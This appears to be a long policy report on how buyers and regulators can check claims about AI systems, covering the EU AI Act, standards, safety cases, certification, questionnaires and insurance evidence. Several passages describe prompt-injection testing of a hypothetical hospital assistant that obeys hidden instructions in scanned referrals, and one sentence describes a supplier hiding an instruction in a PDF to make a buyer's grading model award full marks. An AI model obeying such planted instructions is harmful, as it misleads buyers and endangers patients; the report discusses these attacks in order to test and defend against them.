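Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider (usually the developer) must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it. In most cases the provider can do this itself by checking its quality management system, comparing its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and signing a declaration that the system complies. Where the law requires an outside assessor, the provider uses a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out these assessments.

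The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the standards were late.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
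| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

If the discharge-letter company wanted to sell to a hospital in Dublin, the checks it faced would depend largely on whether its software counted as a medical device. If it did, and the medical-device rules required a notified body, that body would check the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. If it counted as office software, it might not be classed as high-risk. The company therefore has a reason to describe its product as a typing aid, much as a British supplier would prefer the "drafting assistant" tier.

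Products already on the market are also exempt. If the company sells the assistant before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling the same product without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. The exemption could last for years for a lift or a pump, but probably not for a product whose language model needs replacing every few months.

The Act also makes some use of questionnaires. Certain organisations that use high-risk AI must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights, and the EU's AI Office must write a questionnaire template to help them.

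### What harmonised standards do

The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, a high-risk system must be suitably accurate, but the Act doesn't set a level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it matches the law, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't has to show compliance some other way.

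The first of these standards, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The two bodies announced that "this standard changes everything" in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

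That is an exaggeration. EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. Other articles set the requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, and their standards are further behind. The risk-management standard was still a draft out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The cybersecurity standard reached the same stage that month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication date as 12 January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from the European committee on AI and 35 in development.

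The missing standards also affect who does the assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid using a notified body by following harmonised standards. Under the July regulation, a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can avoid one only if it also applies standards or official specifications for all of the Act's requirements on the system itself. EN 18286 covers none of those requirements. Until standards or specifications for them are available, a manufacturer with an excellent quality management system could still need a notified body.

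### Safety integrity levels

Machinery makers have used standards to show safety for decades. They first try to remove a hazard by design, for example by making a robot arm too weak to injure anyone. If that isn't practical, they add a protective device, such as a light barrier that stops the machine, and finally they warn users about any remaining risk. Machine learning is attractive because a weak, slow robot gets little work done, while one that recognises people could work at full speed and slow down only when somebody comes near.

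The recognition software would then be a protective device, so it would need a safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508, the basic international standard, has four levels. For a device that rarely has to act, SIL 1 allows one failure in 10 to 100 uses, and each higher level is ten times stricter. On these numbers alone, an image classifier with one error in 1,000, the best that Adler and Klaes had in mind in 2022, would be on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

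But the numbers apply only to random hardware faults, such as a relay wearing out, because engineers can estimate how often those happen. A software bug causes the same failure every time the same conditions occur, so the standard sets no failure rate for software. It provides only the tables of development methods, from which engineers can choose certain combinations.

Methods such as coding rules and code reviews work when one person writes the logic and another can read it. In a trained model, the logic comes from the data. The company could apply every method in the tables to the few hundred lines of code that load the model without learning whether the model recognises a kneeling worker. The tables have no entry for mislabelled photographs or for a training set with no kneeling workers.

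### The ExamAI proposal

Adler and Klaes took this problem to a workshop in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. The participants included manufacturers, workplace accident insurers and members of standards committees. Instead of new tables for machine learning, the two researchers proposed assurance cases, the general form of safety cases. A manufacturer would start from a standard outline and argue, in this order, that:

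1. Ordinary software could hardly do the job in place of the trained model.
2. The rest of the machine limits the damage when the model is wrong.
3. The manufacturer has made dangerous errors as rare as is reasonably practicable.
4. The remaining error rate is below a stated target.

Using the outline could reveal a bad choice that a table of methods would not. If a pressure mat could detect people as well as a camera with a trained model, the manufacturer would fail at step 1, however carefully it had trained the model.

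One objection at the workshop was that two auditors might read the same assurance case and disagree about whether to accept it. Existing guidance told auditors how to assess a case but not when to pass it. With a table, auditors only have to agree on whether the company used a method. Adler and Klaes suggest that the law could set the top few claims in every case, so auditors would at least judge the same claims, though they could still disagree about the evidence.

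Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a machine's safety case relies on facts about its parts that suppliers may not want to share. A supplier could provide a sealed module that states what its part guarantees and under what conditions, but keeps the supporting argument private. If the discharge-letter company got a module like this from the maker of its language model, it could check whether its own use met the conditions. It couldn't look for flaws in the argument, though, even if it knew things about hospital records that the maker didn't. Adler and Klaes accept that this conflict between secrecy and safety is fundamental.

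The third problem was that very few people have the expertise in both safety engineering and data science needed to write or audit one of these cases. The researchers recommended trying the approach in experimental projects first and funding more work on standards, which small firms can rarely afford to help write.

### Does meeting the rules make a machine safe?

Three years later, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) found much the same gap in the law. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* compares the AI Act with the EU's new Machinery Regulation and finds no structured argument in either for why a machine that meets the requirements is safe. It recommends using safety cases to provide one.

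Adler also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't independent support for the ExamAI proposal. Like Buhl and colleagues, Wolny and colleagues concede that the empirical evidence for safety cases is weak. They also knew of no detailed safety case for AI in machinery, although ExamAI had called for them. Researchers also disagree about how to structure the argument. One popular method breaks down the claim that a system is "sufficiently" safe into claims about "sufficiently" good data and a "sufficiently" correct model. How good the data has to be depends on how good the model is, so an assessor can't assess either claim separately. A manufacturer could follow all the published guidance and still have a notified body reject its case.

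The July 2026 regulation has since taken most machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers in principle won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This saves paperwork, but copying requirements from one law to another doesn't supply the missing argument.

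An aviation study suggests that companies can use both approaches. In *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification* (2013), Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid described how a developer could justify the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes, either by writing an assurance case or by following prescriptive guidelines that specify what developers must do. They concluded that both had a role, and that even a developer that had followed the guidelines benefited from an argument explaining how the resulting evidence showed that the brakes were safe.

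This was a worked example by four safety case specialists, not an experiment, so it can't show which approach prevents more accidents. The conclusion is still plausible, and it probably applies more strongly to language models in hospitals, where nobody has decades of experience to rely on when the reasoning isn't written down.

### The case for independent certification

Companies that spend money on safety also want buyers to notice. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI market to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and so won't pay extra for any of them. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess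 AI risks as good.

Disclosure alone isn't enough, because a company that publishes its product's weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who might sue it. It can avoid this by keeping quiet. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to offer several tiers of certification for AI systems in actual use. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many careful companies already have, and higher tiers would require proof that the system benefits people.

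They also rated ten existing schemes using published documents. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance and on coverage of a system's life cycle, but gave it "none" for real-world impact and for giving the market a useful signal. The AI Act's high-risk rules got "partial" for both. None of the ten schemes requires evidence that a system has any benefit. For the discharge-letter assistant, such evidence might show that patients have fewer medication errors after going home than they do with letters doctors write themselves.

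One objection is that certifiers would need measurements that companies don't yet make. The paper replies that leading AI companies already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers mainly need to standardise and check. This answer works for the lowest tier but less well for the higher ones, because the paper says that there are no mature, widely adopted measures of benefit. It also helps small companies less than large ones, since a company like the maker of the discharge-letter assistant may have little evidence beyond a dose trial.

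The other main objection is that safety is a matter for law, which has democratic authority and can punish companies that break it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that certification would complement the law, with regulation setting the minimum, standards turning it into technical detail, and certifiers checking against the standards. They also argue that certifiers can start work while lawmakers are still catching up. The EU's experience makes that doubtful. Certifiers need standards to check against, and the EU, which passed its law in 2024, had to postpone the high-risk rules partly because the standards weren't ready.

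Buyers might also ignore certificates and choose on price. The paper acknowledges this and recommends writing certification into procurement rules and insurance pricing. SOC 2, a voluntary American audit of how companies protect customer data, became close to compulsory in a similar way, once large customers refused to buy without it. If hospitals refused to buy without certification, the discharge-letter company would get certified whether or not it thought certification was useful.

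### Britain's plan for the assessors

All of these schemes need competent assessors. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, the British government's technology department, reports more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of that market. A hospital that wanted to hire one would have little besides the firm's own website to judge it by.

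The UK government considered several ways to guarantee the quality of AI assurance. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, explains the drawbacks of two in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. Certifying the process an assurance firm follows could lock in methods while AI keeps changing. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) could accredit the firms instead, but it would need technical standards to judge them by, and few exist yet.

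The plan therefore starts with assurance practitioners. BCS, the British professional body for computing, chairs an AI Assurance Consortium that began in June 2026. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that each assurance role needs, and map what information assessors need from their clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). This work is meant to prepare for a professional certification scheme, though BCS's *AI assurance* still lists whether to certify practitioners or only register them as a question to explore.

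The skills framework could help with the shortage of experts that worried participants in the ExamAI workshop. The work on information deals with part of the trade-secrets problem by identifying what assessors need, but it doesn't oblige suppliers to hand that information over.

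## How can anyone tell whether the answers are true?

A supplier that wants a contract has a reason to give the answer the buyer hopes for, but many wrong answers are honest. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025), a paper on insurance against cyberattacks, gives the example of asking how much a company spends each year on IT security. Companies often approve a single IT budget, so whoever fills in the form can't separate out the security part and has to guess. Sridhar (2026), in *Nobody Trusts the Security Questionnaire. We Rely on It Anyway*, describes the usual form as "a self-assessment the sender distrusts and the receiver accepts". Sridhar founded a company that sells compliance software and so has a commercial interest in making this complaint, but buyers and suppliers would probably recognise it.

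### Six ways to check one answer

Suppose the company behind the hypothetical discharge-letter assistant has started working on its one bad answer and now writes, "We test for hidden instructions in documents."

The hospital can't tell from this statement alone whether the company runs hundreds of tests before every release or an engineer once tried a single PDF. A written answer is still useful, because a supplier may be liable for a false one if the contract refers to the form.

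The hospital asks for a supporting document, and the company sends its test procedure. Before each release, a tester is supposed to run 200 referrals containing hidden instructions through the assistant. Somebody has clearly thought about how to test, but the company could have written the procedure the day before and never used it.

Next, the hospital interviews people in several roles, as assessors do in the Carnegie Mellon framework, and speaks to each alone. The security manager describes the procedure exactly as written. The developer who prepares the releases says that the tests take two days, so the team skips them for small updates. Nobody had told the manager about this, so neither of them is lying.

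To find out how often the team skips the tests, the hospital takes the list of this year's eight updates from its own trial installation and asks the company for the test results for each one. The company has results for five. In one of those, the assistant obeyed 4 of the 200 instructions, and the company released the update anyway. If the company had chosen which records to send, it would probably have left out the results for that update.

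The records cover only the company's own tests, which all used white text on a white page. An outside tester writes 300 new referrals, 100 with instructions in white text, 100 with instructions in tiny print and 100 with instructions inside scanned images. The tester runs each referral five times, because a language model can respond differently to the same document. The assistant ignores all the instructions in white text and tiny print but obeys 12 of those in scanned images. The company's answer was partly true, and the hospital would have been wrong to rely on it.

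The strongest check is monitoring the system while it is in use. Every week, the hospital sends the live system a referral for an invented patient that contains a hidden instruction. Software also compares the allergies in each real letter with those in the patient's record. These checks can reveal that a model update has broken the protection, which a test before purchase can't. But a real attack might harm a patient before anyone notices, and the hospital gets this evidence only after it has bought the product.

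A false answer is less likely to pass each successive check, but the checks cover different things. The outside test shows whether the product resists certain attacks today, while the records show whether the company is likely to look for new ones next year. A product could pass the outside test even if its maker had never tested anything, so a hospital that plans to use the assistant for years needs both the test and the records.

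### What a "yes" is worth

The value of a yes depends mostly on how many suppliers would say yes without having the control. Suppose 60% of suppliers test for hidden instructions. Of those that do, 99% say yes on the form, and of those that don't, 70% also say yes. These figures are hypothetical. For 1,000 suppliers, they give:

| | Say yes | Say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 594 | 6 | 600 |
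| Don't run the tests | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Total | 874 | 126 | 1,000 |

Before reading the form, the hospital should have put the probability that a supplier runs the tests at 60%. After a yes, the probability is

594 / (594 + 280) = 68%.

The hospital has therefore learned very little from a yes, and would have learned much more from a no. Only 6 of the 126 suppliers that say no run the tests, so a no lowers the probability that a supplier runs them from 60% to about 5%. Suppliers rarely understate their security, so a buyer can usually believe them when they admit to a gap.

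Now suppose the hospital accepts a yes only if the supplier attaches dated test results, and this cuts false yeses from 70% to 10%. Of the 400 suppliers that don't run the tests, 40 still get through, perhaps with results from another product. The probability after a yes becomes

594 / (594 + 40) = 94%.

The same calculation is simpler with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

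odds after a yes = odds before × (share of true yeses / share of false yeses)

Evidence raises the last term from about 1.4 (0.99/0.70) to 9.9 (0.99/0.10). Making honest suppliers more reliable would hardly change either figure, because 99% of them already answer correctly.

The probability that a yes is true also depends on how common the practice is among suppliers. Testing for hidden instructions is newer than encrypting data, so perhaps only 20% of suppliers do it. A yes without evidence would then raise the probability to just 26%, and a yes with evidence to 71%. Buyers should therefore insist on evidence most when they ask about new kinds of attack, although these are where suppliers have the least evidence to give.

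Requiring evidence can exclude suppliers that run good tests but keep poor records, as a small company might. If only 80% of the suppliers that run the tests could produce results, about 92% of yes answers would still be true, but the hospital would turn away 120 suppliers that had run the tests. It could turn away fewer of them by offering to watch a test instead of insisting on paperwork.

### Would another assessor agree?

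Two assessors may disagree about whether the attached evidence is good enough. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which independent assessors give the same rating to the same answer. The percentage of answers on which they agree is a simple measure of this, but it can be high even when they are mostly guessing.

Suppose two assessors each judge the same 100 answers and accept 80 of them. They both accept 70 and both reject 10, so they agree on 80%. If each had accepted 80 answers at random, they would both have accepted about 64 (80% of 80%) and both rejected about 4 (20% of 20%), and so would have agreed on 68% by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

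κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
= (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68)
= 0.375

As with Fleiss' kappa, a perfect score is 1. These assessors scored 0.375, having achieved 12 of the 32 percentage points available above chance. The rejections show why the score is low. Each assessor rejected 20 answers, but only 10 were rejected by both, so a supplier whose weak answer was rejected by one assessor would have about an even chance of getting it past the other.

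The same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6 if each assessor accepted half the answers, because chance agreement would then be only 50%. So a kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how often the assessors accepted answers. When assessors score answers from 1 to 4, a weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily.

A hospital could fairly easily measure how often assessors agree by having two people rate the same supplier's form independently. If they disagreed often, it could rewrite the descriptions of the rating levels and try again. But high agreement wouldn't prove that the ratings were right, because two assessors who read the same misleading test report could give the same wrong rating.

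### What insurance claims show

Even if the answers are true and the assessors agree, good answers are useful only if they are associated with fewer incidents. The research on this link covers ordinary IT security, such as passwords and software updates. There seems to be no comparable study of questionnaires about AI systems.

Insurers have the most data, because they collect answers before selling a policy and later find out who made a claim. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compares companies' answers on the broker's self-assessment form with American claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. The analysts converted every answer to yes or no. For each question, they divided the probability of a claim or incident among companies that said no by the probability among those that said yes. A ratio above 1 means that companies that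 said yes were less likely to have a claim or incident.

| Question, in short | Said yes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Does software automatically reapply secure settings? | 96% | 5.58 |
| Do you manage administrator rights on individual computers? | 35% | 2.92 |
| Do you aim to fix high-severity flaws within a week? | 24% | 2.19 |
| Do you run a fake phishing campaign at least once a year? | 89% | 1.76 |
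| Do you aim to fix critical flaws within a week? | 53% | 1.57 |

The largest ratio is the least useful for choosing a supplier, because almost every company said yes. It also depends on the few claims made by the 4% that said no. If there were 1,000 companies and 2% of those that said yes made a claim, a ratio of 5.58 would mean only four or five claims among the 40 that said no. Two fewer of those claims would cut the ratio by almost half.

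A promise to fix high-severity flaws quickly was a better predictor than a promise to fix critical flaws quickly, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. One plausible explanation is that most companies try to fix the worst flaws fast, but only well-run companies do the same for the rest. If so, the answer to the high-severity question partly reflects general competence, and a company that changed only this practice to improve its score might not become much safer.

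Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Companies that required it for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, which means they had more claims than companies that didn't. Marsh McLennan treats this as no discernible effect. Companies that said yes to all three questions about it had a ratio of 1.44, and the broker concludes that the control helps only when a company uses it everywhere. That may be right, but the analysts tested each control separately, so they couldn't rule out other explanations. For example, companies facing more attacks may be more likely to adopt multi-factor authentication.

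Marsh McLennan also has an interest in the result, because it arranges cyber insurance and advises clients on which controls insurers want. By the time of the report, insurers were refusing to cover companies without certain controls, so its clients had a strong reason to say they had those controls.

Later figures from the broker show smaller differences. According to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event. If 50 in 1,000 companies without rehearsals had one, about 44 in 1,000 with rehearsals would too. This difference could matter to an insurer with thousands of customers, but it is very little help to a hospital choosing between two suppliers. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the analysis covered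 thousands of organisations. It adds that multi-factor authentication is now so common that having it no longer distinguishes companies much, though how well they use it still does. Companies using phishing-resistant kinds were 9% less likely to have a breach than those using other kinds.

### What independent researchers found

Academic researchers have less data, but they usually aren't selling a product. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a compulsory government survey of Israeli companies from 2020 and 2021. They studied 993 companies that knew about an official set of security instructions. Each company reported which of 20 precautions it had in place and whether it had to deal with a cyberattack in the past year. The average company had 15 precautions, and 46% of the companies had dealt with an attack.

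After the researchers allowed for company size, industry and similar factors, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an attack. This is probably because companies often buy better security after an attack, and those that expect attacks buy more of it in the first place. A form full of good answers can therefore be a sign of past attacks.

To correct for this, Gandal and colleagues used a factor that led companies to take precautions before the attacks in the survey, namely whether they had fully followed the official instructions from June 2017. Companies that had followed them fully reported about one more precaution on average than the others, and 42% of them had dealt with an attack, compared with 49% of the rest. With this correction, each extra precaution was associated with a 4.7 percentage point lower chance of an attack. For large companies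 with online sales and cloud services, six basic precautions together cut the estimated chance from 80% to 42%.

That is a big effect, but the estimate is very uncertain. The p-value was 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval for the six precautions runs from a fall of about 81 percentage points to a rise of about 5. The method also assumes that following the instructions affected attacks only through the precautions on the list. If careful companies also trained their staff better or checked that they followed the rules, the estimate would overstate the effect of the listed precautions. Gandal and colleagues expect it to understate the effect, because some companies may have followed the instructions only after an attack.

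The companies reported the attacks themselves, and the question covered both failed and successful attempts. An earlier version of the study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), points out that a company with poor security might not notice an attack. American and Israeli public science funds paid for the research. The Israeli agency that commissioned the survey also wrote the instructions, so it had some interest in the instructions working.

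The survey left out health care, but Gandal and colleagues cite two studies of American hospitals with a similar pattern. In one, hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches. In the other, which took timing into account, hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to have a later one. A hospital reading a supplier's form could therefore ask whether each control exists, when it started and why.

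In *The Dynamics of Business, Cybersecurity and Cyber-Victimization*, Buil-Gil, Lord and Barrett analysed a British survey of security breaches and found that the most promising measures were hiring security staff in-house and helping employees protect themselves online. A buyer can easily count security staff, but a yes-or-no answer about training is weak evidence that employees would recognise a suspicious email.

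### How well, not whether

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of security controls, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. The best predictors of trouble were how much of a company's network attackers could reach and how quickly the company installed security updates. The review concluded that how a company runs a control matters more than whether the company has it. For example, Microsoft's researchers found that multi-factor authentication cut break-ins to individual accounts by about 99%, but it was the weakest of 11 controls in Marsh McLennan's data on whole companies. One possible reason for the difference is that companies roll it out unevenly, though Microsoft was also studying its own product.

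Another study in the review found that 69% of companies with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom after a ransomware attack, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't restore locked files, so Woods and Seymour suggest it is a sign of a better-run company. This supports reading the results on fixing flaws the same way. A company's yes to a question about a control can predict fewer losses even if the control doesn't prevent them.

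Woods and Seymour had their own conflict of interest in writing the review. Both had positions at Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' networks from the internet, and Woods was also at the University of Edinburgh. In slides for American insurance regulators, published in NAIC's *Cybersecurity (H) Working Group* (2024), they called self-reported answers "unreliable". That view suits Coalition, which sells an alternative. Their review is more balanced, describing a choice between good data on the part of a network that outsiders can see and poor data on the whole network.

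The slides also describe a problem with any study of insurance claims. Once an insurer discovers that a weakness leads to claims, it refuses to cover companies with that weakness or makes them fix it. The remaining customers then differ less on that weakness, so a question about it could stop predicting claims and look less useful than it was.

Some insurers check the answers on their forms by scanning applicants' systems from the internet. Pocock and Poynter's *How broadening our use of cybersecurity data can help insurers* describes a large 2024 study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which compared scan results at underwriting with later claims. According to Captive International's *Gallagher Re unveils new cyber white paper*, scans were particularly good at identifying the worst 20% of risks. If an applicant says it installs updates promptly, the insurer can look for old software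 on the applicant's web servers. A scan would not show whether the discharge-letter assistant obeys hidden instructions, so the hospital would need a technical test for that.

These findings are modest evidence that true answers about ordinary IT are associated with fewer incidents, and much stronger evidence that a yes without details is a poor way to compare companies. The same probably applies to AI, where suppliers have had less time to learn which controls work. The hospital could ask what share of this year's updates the company tested with hidden instructions and how many of those instructions the assistant obeyed, instead of asking only whether it runs such tests.

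### The Cloud Security Alliance's levels

The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body behind the AI-CAIQ self-assessment form, has a scheme called STAR for AI, which began in October 2025 with two levels of checking. At level 1, a company fills in the form and publishes its answers in the Alliance's online registry. No outsider has to verify them, but customers and former employees can read them, which makes a blatant lie riskier than it would be on a private form. At level 2, the company also needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate covers its management system, so an outsider still may not have tested every answer.

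The Alliance also offers an automated review called Valid-AI-ted, in which a language model scores the written answers against the Alliance's guidance. A company that falls short can see which answers were weak, improve them and resubmit. The review can catch vague or incomplete answers that a busy buyer might miss, but the model doesn't inspect the product. If the discharge-letter company claimed to test every update, a clear description could score well even though the team had skipped testing three of eight.

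The guidance behind the form calls for much stronger checks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) recommends an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, by people independent of the teams that build and run the system. They should keep evidence such as logs and test results, and confirm that fixes work, for example by attacking the system again. A company at level 1 can report that it does all this without showing anyone the results.

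Customers have to do some of the checking themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises them to obtain the supplier's audit report, look for gaps that matter for their own use and ask for evidence of AI-specific controls. A report on the discharge-letter assistant might cover encryption and staff logins thoroughly but not mention referrals from outside the hospital. Probably only someone who knew how the hospital received referrals would notice the omission.

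### AI Verify's tests

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify in 2022. The assessment combines questions with technical tests and covers 11 principles, including safety, security, fairness and human oversight. For each principle, the company answers questions about its processes and identifies the documents that support its answers. The original toolkit also tests the model on three of the principles (fairness, explainability and robustness).

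The developer of a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs might answer a process question by saying that the team checked how the model performs on poor images. The toolkit can then blur or darken the test photographs and measure how far accuracy falls. The questionnaire alone would show only that the developer considered the problem, while a drop in accuracy from 95% to 70% would also show that the problem remains.

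A company can run the AI Verify toolkit on its own computers, so it doesn't have to share its model or data. This makes testing more acceptable to companies with trade secrets or patient records, but it also lets them choose the test data. If a company used only sharp photographs of pale skin, the toolkit would calculate the results correctly, but they would still be misleading. AI Verify sets no pass mark and doesn't guarantee that a system is safe.

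The original tests also suit models that sort things into categories or predict numbers, so the company can't use them to judge a discharge letter. Security is one of the eight principles that the company supports only with documents. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation, which now runs the project, released Moonshot, a separate tool for language models that includes standard tests and ways to attack a model with hostile prompts. The company could use Moonshot to test the underlying model, but it would also have to put hidden instructions into realistic referrals and run them through the whole product, including the software that reads PDFs.

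### When a language model writes the answers

Many companies now use language models to fill in security questionnaires. The software typically searches the company's policies and old answers for relevant passages, and a model uses them to write a reply. This saves a lot of tedious work when many customers ask similar questions in different words. It can also make answers more consistent, and some products show the source of each answer so that an employee can check it.

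A fluent answer used to be weak evidence that the answer was true. Explaining how a company tests for hidden instructions, for example, took some knowledge of the subject and was easier for people who had run the tests. Language models could remove that evidence. Suppose that 60% of suppliers have a control, and that 90% of those with it could once describe it convincingly, compared with 20% of those without it. A convincing description would then have raised the probability that a supplier had the control from 60% to 87%. If a language model lets 95% of both groups write a convincing description, the probability stays at 60%.

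Scales that reward well-supported writing, such as CDDO's, are especially vulnerable to answers written by a model. A model could turn "We have tested this" into what looks like a detailed, well-evidenced answer in seconds, and it might invent the test results. An assessor who doesn't open the attachments would be rating the answer only on how it is written.

Many false answers will have a more ordinary cause, which is that companies don't always follow their own policies. For example, a policy might require 200 tests before every release, while the team skips them for small updates. A model that finds the policy will probably write that the company runs 200 tests before every release, because the document doesn't mention the exception. The developer knows about the exception but may no longer see the question.

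Asking the developer to review the draft may not be enough. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI-written safety analysis tend to check what it contains and neglect what it leaves out. They may also doubt themselves when they think of a danger the AI didn't mention, and managers may give them less time because the draft appeared quickly. Siddique assumes, in a theoretical model, that these engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort verifying the draft, but this figure was not measured. The paper is about hazard analysis, and no published study seems to have compared machine-written questionnaire answers with the controls they describe.

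In one arrangement Siddique proposes, people do their own analysis first and then ask the AI for anything they missed. This would work for questionnaires too. The developer could write two rough sentences about what the team really does, and the model could compare them with the policy and point out the skipped tests. The answer would be less polished but more likely to be true.

Buyers also use models to read the answers, so one model may be grading text that another wrote. A supplier could keep revising its answers until the score improved, without changing its product. It could also hide an instruction in an attached PDF for the buyer's model to give full marks, which is the same attack the hospital is asking about.

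The hospital can ask for evidence that is hard to produce without a working control. It could choose three updates and request the raw logs for those dates, or supply its own referral and watch the developer run it. Language models also make some of these checks less work. A language model could write several hundred test referrals in an afternoon, although a person would still have to confirm that the hidden instructions in them resembled real attacks.

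## What have the case studies shown?

A case study of a questionnaire can test whether people can use the questions, whether the questions uncover real problems, whether the ratings are accurate, and whether using the questionnaire makes AI systems better. For the hypothetical discharge-letter assistant, a hospital could test whether people can use the questions by watching the company's staff fill in the 20-question grid. To test whether the grid uncovers real problems, the hospital would need a list of the assistant's problems from another source, such as months of testing, because the grid alone can't show which problems it missed. To check the ratings, it would compare them with test results and see whether a second assessor gave the same ones.

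The fourth is much harder to test. Suppose 10% of AI products cause a serious incident each year, and using the grid would cut this to 5%. A study comparing products with and without the grid would need about 430 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The published trials cover between 2 and 28 systems or companies, so none could have measured even a benefit this large.

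### Eight research projects in Australia

In early 2023, Lee and colleagues tried CSIRO's question bank on eight projects at an Australian national research organisation, in fields such as food, health and energy. They interviewed the leader of every project and, in most cases, the people in charge of its main parts. A risk assessor asked the questions while one or two observers listened.

Each 90-minute interview covered 24 to 40 questions, three to five per ethical principle. The introduction and wrap-up took 10 minutes, which left two or three minutes per question. That is enough time to find out whether a project has thought about a risk, but hardly enough to look at any evidence. A few months later, the team held a second round of interviews with more detailed questions about the risks raised in the first.

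The assessors judged the answers by rating the probability and impact of each risk on a three-by-three matrix. They recorded each risk in a register, with its causes and any existing safeguards. The ratings were based on what project staff said and how the assessors interpreted it. Lee and colleagues don't report comparing the answers with documents or test results, or having two people rate the same risk separately.

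The best example of a problem the questions uncovered comes from a drug-discovery project. Its leader hadn't considered the project's intellectual property agreements with outside universities, which affected whether the team could share chemical formulas stored in university repositories. The oversight could have led to an expensive legal dispute, but it has little to do with safety.

Across the eight projects, accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because teams hadn't written down who was responsible for what or kept records that others could trace. Contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision, was rated low-risk, but the projects were at an early stage and had few real users who could challenge one. This rating might change after launch.

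Lee and colleagues treat the second round as confirmation that the question bank highlights the critical risks. This evidence is weak because the same teams answered questions from the same bank, so both rounds would have missed any risk the bank doesn't cover. A better check would be to compare the risk registers with any problems the eight projects have had since. Almost four years have passed, so there have probably been some.

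The trial also couldn't test whether technical staff's answers are a useful check on executives' answers, because the leaders of these small research teams were researchers themselves and could answer questions at all three levels. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true of a company, where people often know only their own part of the work.

### An investors' version for 28 companies

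From April 2023 to April 2024, the CSIRO team worked with investors on the 42-question version of the question bank for judging companies. They spoke with 28 companies that used or developed AI, and chose 5 to 10 questions to suit the company in each interview. They also held workshops in which investors and industry specialists tried out drafts.

The workshops led to several changes. Investors wanted a quick overview, so the team added one broad question for each ethical principle, such as whether the system benefits people, society and the environment. The team also rewrote questions containing technical terms that general readers didn't understand. Investors also asked how to tell a good answer from a poor one, which led to the measures of quality and the instructions for judging answers.

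The team repeatedly tested the drafts and revised them in response, which is fairly good evidence that investors can use the questions. But the feedback was about whether the questions were clear and practical, not whether companies answered them truthfully. If a company reported that it had defined 90% of its AI roles, the investor would still need to ask for a list of those roles.

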